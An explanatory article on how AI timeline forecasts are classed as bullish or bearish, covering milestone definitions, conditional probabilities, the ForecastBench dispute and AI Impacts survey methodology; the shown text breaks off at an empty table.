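# Bullish and bearish AI forecasters: what the labels mean and whether the two camps differ systematically

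## What "bullish" and "bearish" mean, and who the forecasters are

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting is the attempt to predict when AI systems will be able to do particular things, from fixing a bug in real software to doing everything an office worker does. Commentators call forecasters bullish if they expect these milestones soon and bearish if they expect them late. The labels are exact only when a forecast for a defined milestone is compared with a stated reference forecast. The forecast is bullish if it puts the milestone earlier than the reference does, and bearish if it puts it later. Forecasters call their prediction of when a milestone will be reached a "timeline".

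Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive differ by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, noted that some heads of leading AI companies expected it within one to four years, while a large survey of AI researchers had produced a median answer of 2047. Officials and investors plan around such forecasts, so it matters whether groups of forecasters differ in a consistent direction, and whether either camp has been more accurate on questions whose outcomes are already known.

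### Two words from the stock market

On a stock exchange, a bull buys expecting the price to rise, and a bear sells expecting it to fall. "Bear" is the older term. Merriam-Webster's *The History of 'Bull' and 'Bear' Markets* traces it to a proverb against selling the bear's skin before catching the bear. The earliest English example in the etymological essay *bull & bear markets* (2020) comes from a letter of 1567. By the early eighteenth century, English speculators were selling "bearskins", shares they did not yet own, at the current price for later delivery. If the price fell before delivery, the seller bought the shares at the lower price, handed them over and kept the difference.

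The market terms "bull" and "bear" both appear in Susanna Centlivre's play *A Bold Stroke for a Wife*, staged by 1718. One broker asks another which of the two he is today, and the man replies that he is a bull but has a good put for next week (a put is a right to sell at a fixed price, which is valuable if the market drops). Podcaster Dwarkesh Patel held the two views in the opposite order about AI, calling himself "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025). He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade or two but doubted that it would come in the next few years. Definitions of AGI vary, and Patel's was AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

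In a stock market, people are bullish or bearish relative to a current price. AI forecasting has no such price, so the label depends on whom a forecaster is compared with. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was at least a decade away. *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?* (Roytburg, 2025) reported the alarm that followed in the technology industry. Karpathy agreed that he was five to ten times more pessimistic than many public predictions, but he also wrote that ten years ought to count as "a very bullish timeline for AGI".

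Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judged that the people who answered one survey about 2025 were "more bullish on rapid near-term AI progress" than nearly everyone else in the world. Views within Epoch also varied widely. In a recorded conversation about AI timelines between Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, both then researchers at Epoch, Barnett introduced himself as the bull case and Erdil as the bearish case. He added that his own view might not sound very bullish to anyone who had been listening to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic.

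Even within a small group, who counts as most bullish can change within months. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called Daniel Kokotajlo "the most bullish of us" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. In August 2026 he had given even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. By November, all the group's forecasters thought such an AI was likely in 2027. Kokotajlo's August forecast was the group's boldest when he made it, but it would have been the most cautious by November.

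People also apply the words to things other than dates. Patel was puzzled that some forecasters with short timelines were "bullish" on reinforcement learning, the practice of training a model on tasks with checkable results. He argued that if a machine that learns like a person were close, nobody would need to train today's models to use spreadsheets and web browsers first. The commentator Ed Zitron, whom Understanding AI lists among the skeptics, expects OpenAI to collapse because its costs will exceed its income. That is bearish in the old stock-market sense, and it doesn't imply long timelines, since a company can go bankrupt while the technology advances on schedule.

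### How to read a forecast

A careful forecaster gives probabilities instead of a single date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. It covered several milestones, including high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The year at which the probability reaches 50%, here 2047, is called the median year. Half the probability lies later, some of it perhaps on HLMI never arriving, so the median year is not a predicted arrival date, though it is easy to misread as one.

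The word "median" can be confusing because it also describes groups. The median forecaster is the one whose answer falls in the middle when everyone's answers are put in order, and that forecaster has a median year of their own.

The median can also change if the question assumes that AGI will arrive by a certain date. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and ordinary people. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Someone with those views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. For the overall chance to be 50%, the conditional chance must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, which linear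 interpolation between 2050 and 2065 places around 2057. Reporting this forecaster's median as 2050 without the condition would therefore make them seem about seven years too bullish.

Nobody can score a forecast until its question resolves, meaning that a known outcome settles it. Questions about benchmarks are fairly easy to resolve. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, such as the 500 programming problems from real projects that make up SWE-bench Verified, and a system's score is usually the share it gets right. A question about the best score at the end of a given year has an answer soon after the year ends. AGI has no comparable measure, so LEAP's organizers chose to settle its arrival by a vote. AGI will count as having arrived when more than half the panel agrees that it exists, under a definition that compares AI with strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation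 and caps its cost at five times that of human labor.

Some questions never resolve. The website AI Digest asked forecasters whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions, but OpenAI dropped that risk category in April 2025.

### Soon, important, good

Expecting AI soon, expecting it to matter enormously and expecting it to go well are separate beliefs, and plenty of forecasters hold one without the others. They are easy to confuse, and "bullish" also sounds like approval, perhaps because a stock-market bull makes money when he is right.

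AI could advance quickly without soon having large effects, because a technology has to spread before it changes much. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely deployed; and when productivity or employment measurably shifts. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the adoption of electricity. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 could both be right.

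For example, Barnett's median forecast for the capabilities that could drive economic growth of 30% a year was ten to fifteen years, possibly less. His median for the growth itself was twenty years or slightly more, because he was only 70 to 80% sure that it would follow from the capabilities.

Economists show the same split more starkly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described three degrees of progress by 2030 and asked people to judge what AI could do, regardless of how widely it would be used. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost any freelance software job that would take an experienced person five days. Economists gave, on average, a 61.4% chance that progress would be at least that fast. Yet the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, only half a percentage point above the typical medium-run forecast.

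Patel thinks this gap is largely an excuse for abilities that AI lacks. He argues that skilled immigrants find useful work at once and that a machine with the same abilities would be even easier to take on, so slow adoption is a sign that the abilities are missing. If he is right, speed and importance are nearly the same question for full AGI. They would still differ for lesser milestones, which make up most of the milestones forecasters can score today.

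Whether AI's effects will be good is a separate question, and some of the most bullish forecasters are also among the most frightened. Of the respondents Epoch AI called bullish, half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction, above 10%. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast up to 2027 and, in the same post, called for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development.

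LEAP's organizers ask about importance and value separately. They measure importance on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a technology of the decade and electricity is a technology of the century. Experts thought electricity's level was the most likely one for AI by 2040. On value, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public said AI's effect on the United States over twenty years would be positive. AI's value can also be positive in some respects and negative in others. A later round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and cybercrime. The next round covered benefits, and the institute titled its summary *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

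The word "optimistic" causes more confusion than "bullish" or "bearish" because it can describe either how soon forecasters expect advances in AI or how much good they expect from them. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes people working specifically on AGI as "around two decades more optimistic" than other AI researchers, meaning that their predicted dates are about twenty years earlier. Ege Erdil, looking back on his own record with Barnett, similarly said he had been too "pessimistic" about AI's progress in mathematics, meaning that he had expected it to be slower. But when the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts view AI "more optimistically" than the public, it means that they expect more good to come of it. A reader who sees the word in a headline therefore has to check which question the forecasters were answering.

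### Who makes the forecasts

Studies usually compare other forecasters with published AI researchers. These researchers are domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, but the selection criteria vary by study. Sandkühler and colleagues invited people who had published in top-tier AI venues. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) also include economists and technologists, so findings about them may not apply to AI researchers specifically.

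Staff of AI companies see unreleased systems and have a stake in the result. Karger and colleagues surveyed them as a separate group. Company leaders mostly make their forecasts in interviews and essays, without a questionnaire or a fixed definition. Roytburg cites Amodei's expectation that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all things", and a prediction by Sam Altman of OpenAI that it would surpass any human in any specialty by 2030. A chief executive who is raising money has reason to give an early date, and his engineers may not share his view.

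Superforecasters are generalists who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The term comes from research that Mellers and colleagues described in 2014. Superforecasters' skill is well documented, but it is much less certain that this skill carries over from predicting elections and wars within the next year or so to predicting a technology without precedent. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it fully does.

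Forecasting communities consist of people who choose to publish forecasts on a platform, in an open survey or on a blog. Metaculus and Manifold are the best-known platforms, and AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* arranges their median predictions in a calendar. AI Digest also ran the survey whose respondents Epoch found so bullish. It recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, and 421 people answered. Of these, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years of it or less. The distinction between this group and the researchers is not sharp, since one person can belong to both.

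The general public, finally, means ordinary survey respondents whom nobody picked for expertise or for a forecasting record.

"Public forecaster" can mean a person who forecasts in public or a member of the public who answers a forecasting question. AI Impacts uses the first sense when it writes that most public AI predictions come from AI and AGI researchers, and in that sense the public forecaster and the researcher are often the same person. In LEAP, "the public" has the second sense, and the public expected AI to master long software tasks later than the experts did. Whether public forecasters are more bullish than AI researchers therefore depends on whether the researchers are compared with 421 people who follow AI Digest or with a sample of ordinary Americans.

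## How to class a forecast as bullish or bearish

The first step in classing a forecast is to fix the milestone and its definition. The next steps are to get the forecaster's probabilities for several dates, convert any conditional probabilities into unconditional ones, and choose a reference forecast made at about the same time. The two forecasts should be compared only after these steps, because skipping one can reverse the label.

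### Fix the milestone

In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich ended the list of predictions in his annual *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027". He grades his predictions each year, and counts one with several conditions as correct only if all of them are met. But he did not define AGI, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean essay on whether anyone will be able to grade the new prediction. In a year he could declare success under a loose definition while a critic declared failure under a strict one. Without a definition, readers also can't tell how bullish the prediction is, because 2027 is a cautious date if today's models almost meet the definition he has in mind.

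Different definitions can distort a comparison even when both forecasters state them. LEAP's AGI has to be on the market and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used a less demanding definition, AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In his June 2026 post *My AI Opinions*, he gave such AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. A system could meet his definition but not LEAP's if it was unreleased, exceeded LEAP's cost limit or couldn't do the remaining tenth of jobs. One person answering both questions should therefore give LEAP's milestone a later date.

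Alexander also estimated how long adoption would take, putting even odds on AI doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of becoming able to do 90% of them. Treating his adoption date as his AGI date would make him look years more bearish than he is.

Forecasters can be classed as bullish despite a mismatch in definitions if they expect a harder milestone sooner than the reference forecaster expects an easier one. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. This milestone is harder than Alexander's, yet they gave it a higher probability than he gave his own. The comparison is still imperfect, because the forecasts were made five months apart and Lifland and colleagues assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI development by much.

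### Get probabilities for several dates

A single year in a forecast might be the forecaster's median, the most likely year, or a year by which the event could happen. The AI Futures Project published its best-known work, the scenario *AI 2027*, in April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The authors kept 2027 in the title because it had been Kokotajlo's median when they began writing and was still close to what most of them thought was the most likely year. A reader who mistook 2027 for their median would think Kokotajlo one year more bullish than he was and Lifland four years more bullish.

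The most likely year usually comes before the median in these forecasts, because the probability rises quickly to a peak and then trails off over many decades. So a forecaster can name 2028 as the most likely year and still think the milestone will probably come later.

Having three dates from each forecaster removes much of this confusion. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published such dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* for an "automated coder", an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

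| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's and Halstead's forecasts for the arrival of an automated coder look identical at the 10% mark, but their medians are 14 months apart and their 90% marks are almost twenty years apart. Asking them only how soon an automated coder might plausibly arrive would not have revealed this disagreement.

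### Remove the conditions

Many forecasts hold only if something else happens, and the condition is easy to lose when people repeat the number. The LEAP experts' median year of 2050, for instance, assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplication removes that condition:

P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, given AGI before 2100)

If one person had given all the median expert answers, that person would see an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, they would give it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, the overall median is 2057 or 2058. A steeper rise just after 2050 would make the median earlier, but still later than 2050.

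The adjustment can change who counts as more bullish. Suppose a second forecaster is 95% sure of AGI before 2100 and, if it comes, gives it a 50% chance by 2054 and 75% by 2065. The imaginary LEAP expert has the earlier conditional median, 2050 rather than 2054, and so looks more bullish. But the second forecaster reaches an overall 50% in 2055, two years before the LEAP expert, because that is when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 53%. A forecaster who gives AGI only a 45% chance before 2100 has no overall median this century, however early the conditional dates are.

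Strictly, nobody can combine group medians in this way, because different people may supply the median answer to each part. Imagine a panel of three:

| Panelist | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| C | 30% | 90% | 27% |

The median answers to the two parts are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the three overall forecasts is 28.5%. Multiplying the medians would work if the panelists who were surest of AGI also expected it soonest, because the same person would then give the median answer to both parts. That may be roughly true of LEAP, but checking it requires the individual answers. The figure of 2057 or 2058 therefore describes a hypothetical expert who gave the median answer to both parts, and only approximates the panel's forecast.

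The panel settles the question by vote, so panelists were forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it first exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument over whether it has arrived, should answer 2050. That answer would look five years too bearish next to a forecast of when AGI will first exist.

A vote can move answers even further from probabilities, as another LEAP question shows. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, slow, moderate or rapid progress, in December 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post announcing the panel, objected that the answers might not be probabilities. A panelist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, but that doesn't mean the panelist sees a 30% chance of rapid progress. The commenter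 had also complained that the institute reported the answers as probabilities of each scenario, when the question was which of the three would match reality best. The institute agreed to correct that. The AGI question does ask for a probability, so only the delay before a vote affects the answers.

Other conditions are harder to remove. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures forecasters admitted that they had not made clear whether they were predicting what would actually happen or what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. Some of them had been assuming full speed, though their supplementary materials implied otherwise. From August 2026, all their forecasts assume full speed. Multiplying these forecasts by the chance of full speed doesn't give an overall forecast, because the milestone could still arrive after a slowdown.

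For example, suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2027 at full speed and 10% with a slowdown, and gives the slowdown a 30% chance. The overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%, so the milestone goes from likely to slightly unlikely. The forecasters chose not to estimate the slowdown because they thought the full-speed forecast was more informative. That is reasonable, but their dates will look more bullish than their full views when compared with forecasts that allow for regulation or a pause.

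### Choose a reference of the same date

AI forecasts go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project reported in spring 2026 that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. A forecaster who expected it at the end of 2028 throughout that period would have started out more bullish than Kokotajlo and ended up more bearish.

Evidence can change even while a survey is open. LEAP's spring wave included a question about METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that AI can complete 80% of the time. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. A panelist who predicted three hours was therefore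 expecting the record to double if they answered on the first day, but expecting no further progress that year if they answered on the last.

Alexander's June forecast and LEAP's spring wave are close enough in time to compare. His median was 2034, and the imaginary LEAP expert's was 2057 or 2058. He gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by 2045, while the LEAP expert, by interpolation, gave it about 31%. He is bullish relative to that expert at every date he named. But the gap of about 23 years is a poor measure of how much more bullish he is, because his milestone was easier and didn't require a vote, and differences in wording alone have moved AI researchers' median answers by decades.

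### Compare more than the median

Which of two forecasters is more bullish can depend on the date. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195. Lifland gave the same probabilities for 2028 and 2165. So Kokotajlo was slightly more bullish about the near future, but he thought it more likely than Lifland did that superintelligence would not exist by 2165. Calling one forecaster more bullish without giving a date is accurate only if that forecaster gives the higher probability at every date.

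Those ranges span 168 and 137 years, even though Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. The two camps' forecasts overlap far more than a reader would expect from their medians. In the August forecasts for an automated coder, Lifland's median came 26 months after Kokotajlo's, but Lifland still gave at least a 10% chance that it would arrive before Kokotajlo's median date. Two such people could argue in public about whether timelines are short or long while agreeing that the milestone might arrive in the next two years but could easily take longer.

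Forecasters have good reason to keep their timelines broad. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and a forecaster who settles on a range of a few years has to believe that most of those who disagree have misread the evidence. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Narrow forecasts also fare badly when something unexpected happens. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated from a METR report that AI was speeding up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

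Disagreement alone doesn't prove that all forecasters should be equally unsure, since some may have better evidence, and new evidence should eventually narrow the range. Broad timelines are also hard to communicate, because most people who hear that AGI could come next year or in 2100 will conclude that the forecaster has no idea. A broad timeline also doesn't determine what to do. A government that gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance within five years could sensibly put well over a fifth of its effort into that case, because it would have the least time to prepare for it. It is therefore a mistake to class people by what they work on or how urgently they talk, since someone who works only on short timelines may have the same forecast as someone writing a book for readers in 2035.

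### The dispute over ForecastBench

In February 2026 two organizations that both work with superforecasters disagreed about whether to call them bullish. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs both LEAP and ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems' forecasts with ones superforecasters made in 2024. FRI had asked LEAP's participants when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. FRI's summary described superforecasters as "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress".

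Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, rejected the word. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) drew on the reasons participants gave with their dates. Many who expected an early AI win thought it wouldn't mean much. The human score came from a single exercise in 2024, and AI systems were answering different questions, so FRI had to adjust statistically for difficulty. Many questions concerned weather, sport or financial data, where a machine's access to data matters more than judgment. New systems also entered every two weeks, and one participant noted that with enough attempts one of them would eventually pass by luck. Another superforecaster disagreed about the speed and expected the last stretch to be "brutally hard" for AI.

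FRI was right to call the superforecasters bullish on speed. The milestone was defined, the groups answered in the same survey, and the superforecasters' median was the earliest. People who expect a milestone early because they think it's an easy one are still bullish about that milestone. Good Judgment's stronger point is that the rest of FRI's phrase, "automated forecasting progress", covers much more than one benchmark, including the geopolitical questions on which many participants thought AI was weak. The superforecasters' answers show that they were more bullish than experts and the public about AI beating the ForecastBench score, but don't show that they were bullish about AI forecasting in general.

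The argument resumed in July, when the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, the first time any model had done so. Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the humans in the comparison had worked largely alone in July 2024 and had rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do best in teams that keep revising. Good Judgment also questioned whether the leading systems were forecasting or just copying market prices. Forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had correlated 0.994 with the market prices it was shown.

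A contest with current human forecasters avoids relying on the old baseline, and the result was nearly a tie. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, though probably not yet on conditional ones. Parity isn't the same as beating the superforecasters' score, but the group that forecast the earliest date seems to have been closest on how fast AI would improve. Good Judgment could still be right that the benchmark leaves out much of what its clients pay for.

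### A checklist for using the label

1. Write down the milestone, its definition, and who decides whether it has happened.
2. Get the years by which the forecaster gives it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. If there is only one year, find out what it stands for.
3. Convert conditional probabilities into overall ones. If that isn't possible, compare only forecasts that share the condition.
4. Name the reference forecast and give the date of both.
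5. Compare the medians, then check whether the order is the same at the early and late ends.
6. Attach the label to that milestone only, as in "bullish on ForecastBench relative to the median LEAP expert in February 2026".

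## What AI researchers expect, and how the survey method changes the answer

The usual reference forecast for AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. In the latest round, from December 2024, researchers gave a 50% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by 2042 and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reported both figures after AI Impacts published the round in September 2026. The two milestones are nearly the same, so anyone who compares a forecaster with "AI researchers" can choose between reference dates 56 years apart.

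### Who answers

Only researchers who had published at a leading AI venue in the previous year were invited. The 2016 and 2022 rounds used NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. Respondents were not chosen for eminence or interest in forecasting, and a doctoral student with one accepted paper counted as much as the head of a laboratory. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

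In 2023 the organizers had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%, compared with 17% in 2022. In 2024 they sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. They analyzed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people they had invited by mistake.

Those response rates are ordinary for a survey this large. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a reply to critics by the survey's leader, cites an analysis that puts the expected response rate at about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 4%.

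### The dates so far

| Round | HLMI: 50% chance by | Every occupation: 50% chance by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sources differ slightly on the older figures. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round, and Sandkühler and colleagues give both 2136 and 2138 for the 2016 forecast about occupations.

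The 2016 forecast put HLMI 45 years away, and the 2024 forecast put it 18 years away. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when the median year moved 13 years earlier in about 14 months. But the year by which researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance moved later, from 2025 when asked in 2016 to 2027 when asked in 2023. The 2023 group was 14 years more bullish than the 2016 group at the median, but slightly more bearish about the near future.

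### Every task or every occupation

The second milestone, which the survey calls "full automation of labor", arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply, as HLMI requires, could presumably do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, or at least not much later. But in every round, the researchers predicted that it would come decades later.

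Slow adoption can't explain this unless respondents ignored their instructions. The instructions in both questions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to disregard jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

Sandkühler and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the full-automation dates may allow for wars and other catastrophes. This could account for only part of the gap. In the 2023 round, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% in 2047, while the one for full automation did not reach 20% until 2051. For the condition alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption before 2047, even if they thought it would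 rule out full automation completely.

The other difference is what respondents had been asked just before. Those given the full-automation question first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and forecast when that would happen. Someone who has just thought about the job most difficult to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. In 2023, the most common category of write-in answer, with 91 responses, was computing and mathematical occupations, the respondents' own field.

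This can't be the whole explanation either, because respondents already give late dates for specific occupations before they reach the question about the last occupation. In the combined 2023 forecast, machines replace surgeons and AI researchers after HLMI, although HLMI by definition includes every task those jobs involve. People seem to find it easier to imagine a machine doing any task than doing a particular person's job. Perhaps they think of a job as including things that a list of tasks leaves out, such as deciding what needs doing and taking the blame when something goes wrong.

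Another possible explanation is that many respondents hadn't thought much about it. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz was baffled that they seemed to expect AI to outperform people at everything and then "sit on that for several generations". Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive, which offers some support for this explanation. A researcher who spends the week improving an image classifier may never have needed an opinion on this, and an opinion formed in the few minutes a survey allows is likely to depend on the wording.

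For classifying other forecasters, the gap between the HLMI and full-automation dates matters more than its cause. Someone who expects machines to be able to do all human work by 2070 is 28 years more bearish than AI researchers by the 2024 HLMI date, but 28 years more bullish by the full-automation date. The hypothetical LEAP expert, whose overall median for AGI was 2057 or 2058, would also be bearish by the first date and bullish by the second, though LEAP defines AGI differently again. Forecasts in the early 2030s, such as Scott Alexander's, are bullish by either date, so the choice of date changes only how bullish they are.

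People who quote a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, looked at 20 publications that cited the survey. Seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of these gave only the HLMI date, and one also gave the later date for full automation. This makes researchers seem more bullish than their answers as a whole justify, and forecasters with short timelines look less unusual by comparison.

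### A date for a probability, or a probability for a date

The survey also varies how respondents give their answers. A random half get the "fixed-probabilities" version and estimate how many years it will take to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone. The other half get the "fixed-years" version and estimate the probability of reaching it within 10, 20 and 40 years (50 years for full automation).

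The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of these two ways of asking about the same beliefs. In 2023, the median year for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040 (17 years away) among the half who gave dates and 2057 (34 years away) among the half who gave probabilities for fixed years. The published 2047 combines the two sets of answers, and another way of combining them would have been just as defensible. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022.

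The effect appears in the answers even before any curve-fitting. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%, and gave 50% only for 40 years. The gap is larger for full automation. Half the people asked for a date said the chance would reach 10% within 40 years, but half of those asked for a probability gave 10% or less even for 50 years.

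A difference of 17 years is larger than some of the gaps between groups of forecasters. Sandkühler and colleagues note that in 2023 the Metaculus median for its own definition of general AI was 2039. That is one year earlier than the date from the half of the researchers who were asked for dates, and eight years earlier than the researchers' headline date for HLMI. Only the comparison with the headline date makes the Metaculus community look distinctly more bullish. The definitions differ, so this doesn't prove that the two groups agreed, but an eight-year gap between a platform and a survey could come entirely from how each one asks the question.

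### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, not a complete forecast. The organizers use a two-step process to turn these pairs into a single curve that shows the chance of HLMI by each future year.

The organizers first fit a smooth curve to each person's three points. Suppose someone gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50, which were the median answers to the fixed-probabilities question in 2023. The organizers use a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero, rises and then flattens out. One number controls its shape and another stretches it along the time axis. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years, the curve is close to the person's answers, reaching 10% after 4.9 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after about 53. The organizers choose the curve that minimizes the squared differences between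 the stated and fitted probabilities.

Since the gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, it can't always pass through three points. In the worst cases it fits only two of them. Adamczewski found that one respondent had given a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the combined forecast, because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

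The organizers then average everyone's curves. For each year *t* they take the mean of the individual probabilities:

P(HLMI by year *t*) = [P₁(*t*) + P₂(*t*) + … + P*ₙ*(*t*)] ÷ *n*

The year in which this average reaches 50% is the published median year. The obvious alternative is to take the median respondent's probability for each year. An imaginary panel of three shows how the results differ:

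| | By 2035 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullish respondent | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Middle respondent | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Bearish respondent | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Mean | 27% | 43% | 67% |
| Median | 10% | 30% | 80% |

The bullish respondent pulls the mean up in the early years, and the bearish one pulls it down in the late years. The mean therefore gives a wider forecast than the median, with more chance of both very early and very late arrival. Adamczewski found this pattern for every human-level milestone he examined.

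Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would give a useless result, because some respondents wrote "never", which the organizers coded as 100 million years. In the 2023 data, the median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years.

Another method, which many statisticians favor, is to take the geometric mean of the odds. This gives extreme opinions their full weight, so the difference between an answer of 0.1% and one of 1% matters, though it barely changes the ordinary mean. The method doesn't work here because too many respondents answer exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% is enough to make the whole group's forecast zero.

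### How far a reanalysis moves the date

Adamczewski combined the 2023 answers into a new forecast, using the flexible curves and the median. He also pooled answers to the HLMI and full-automation questions with equal weight, reasoning that both questions are about the same thing.

| 2023 data | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
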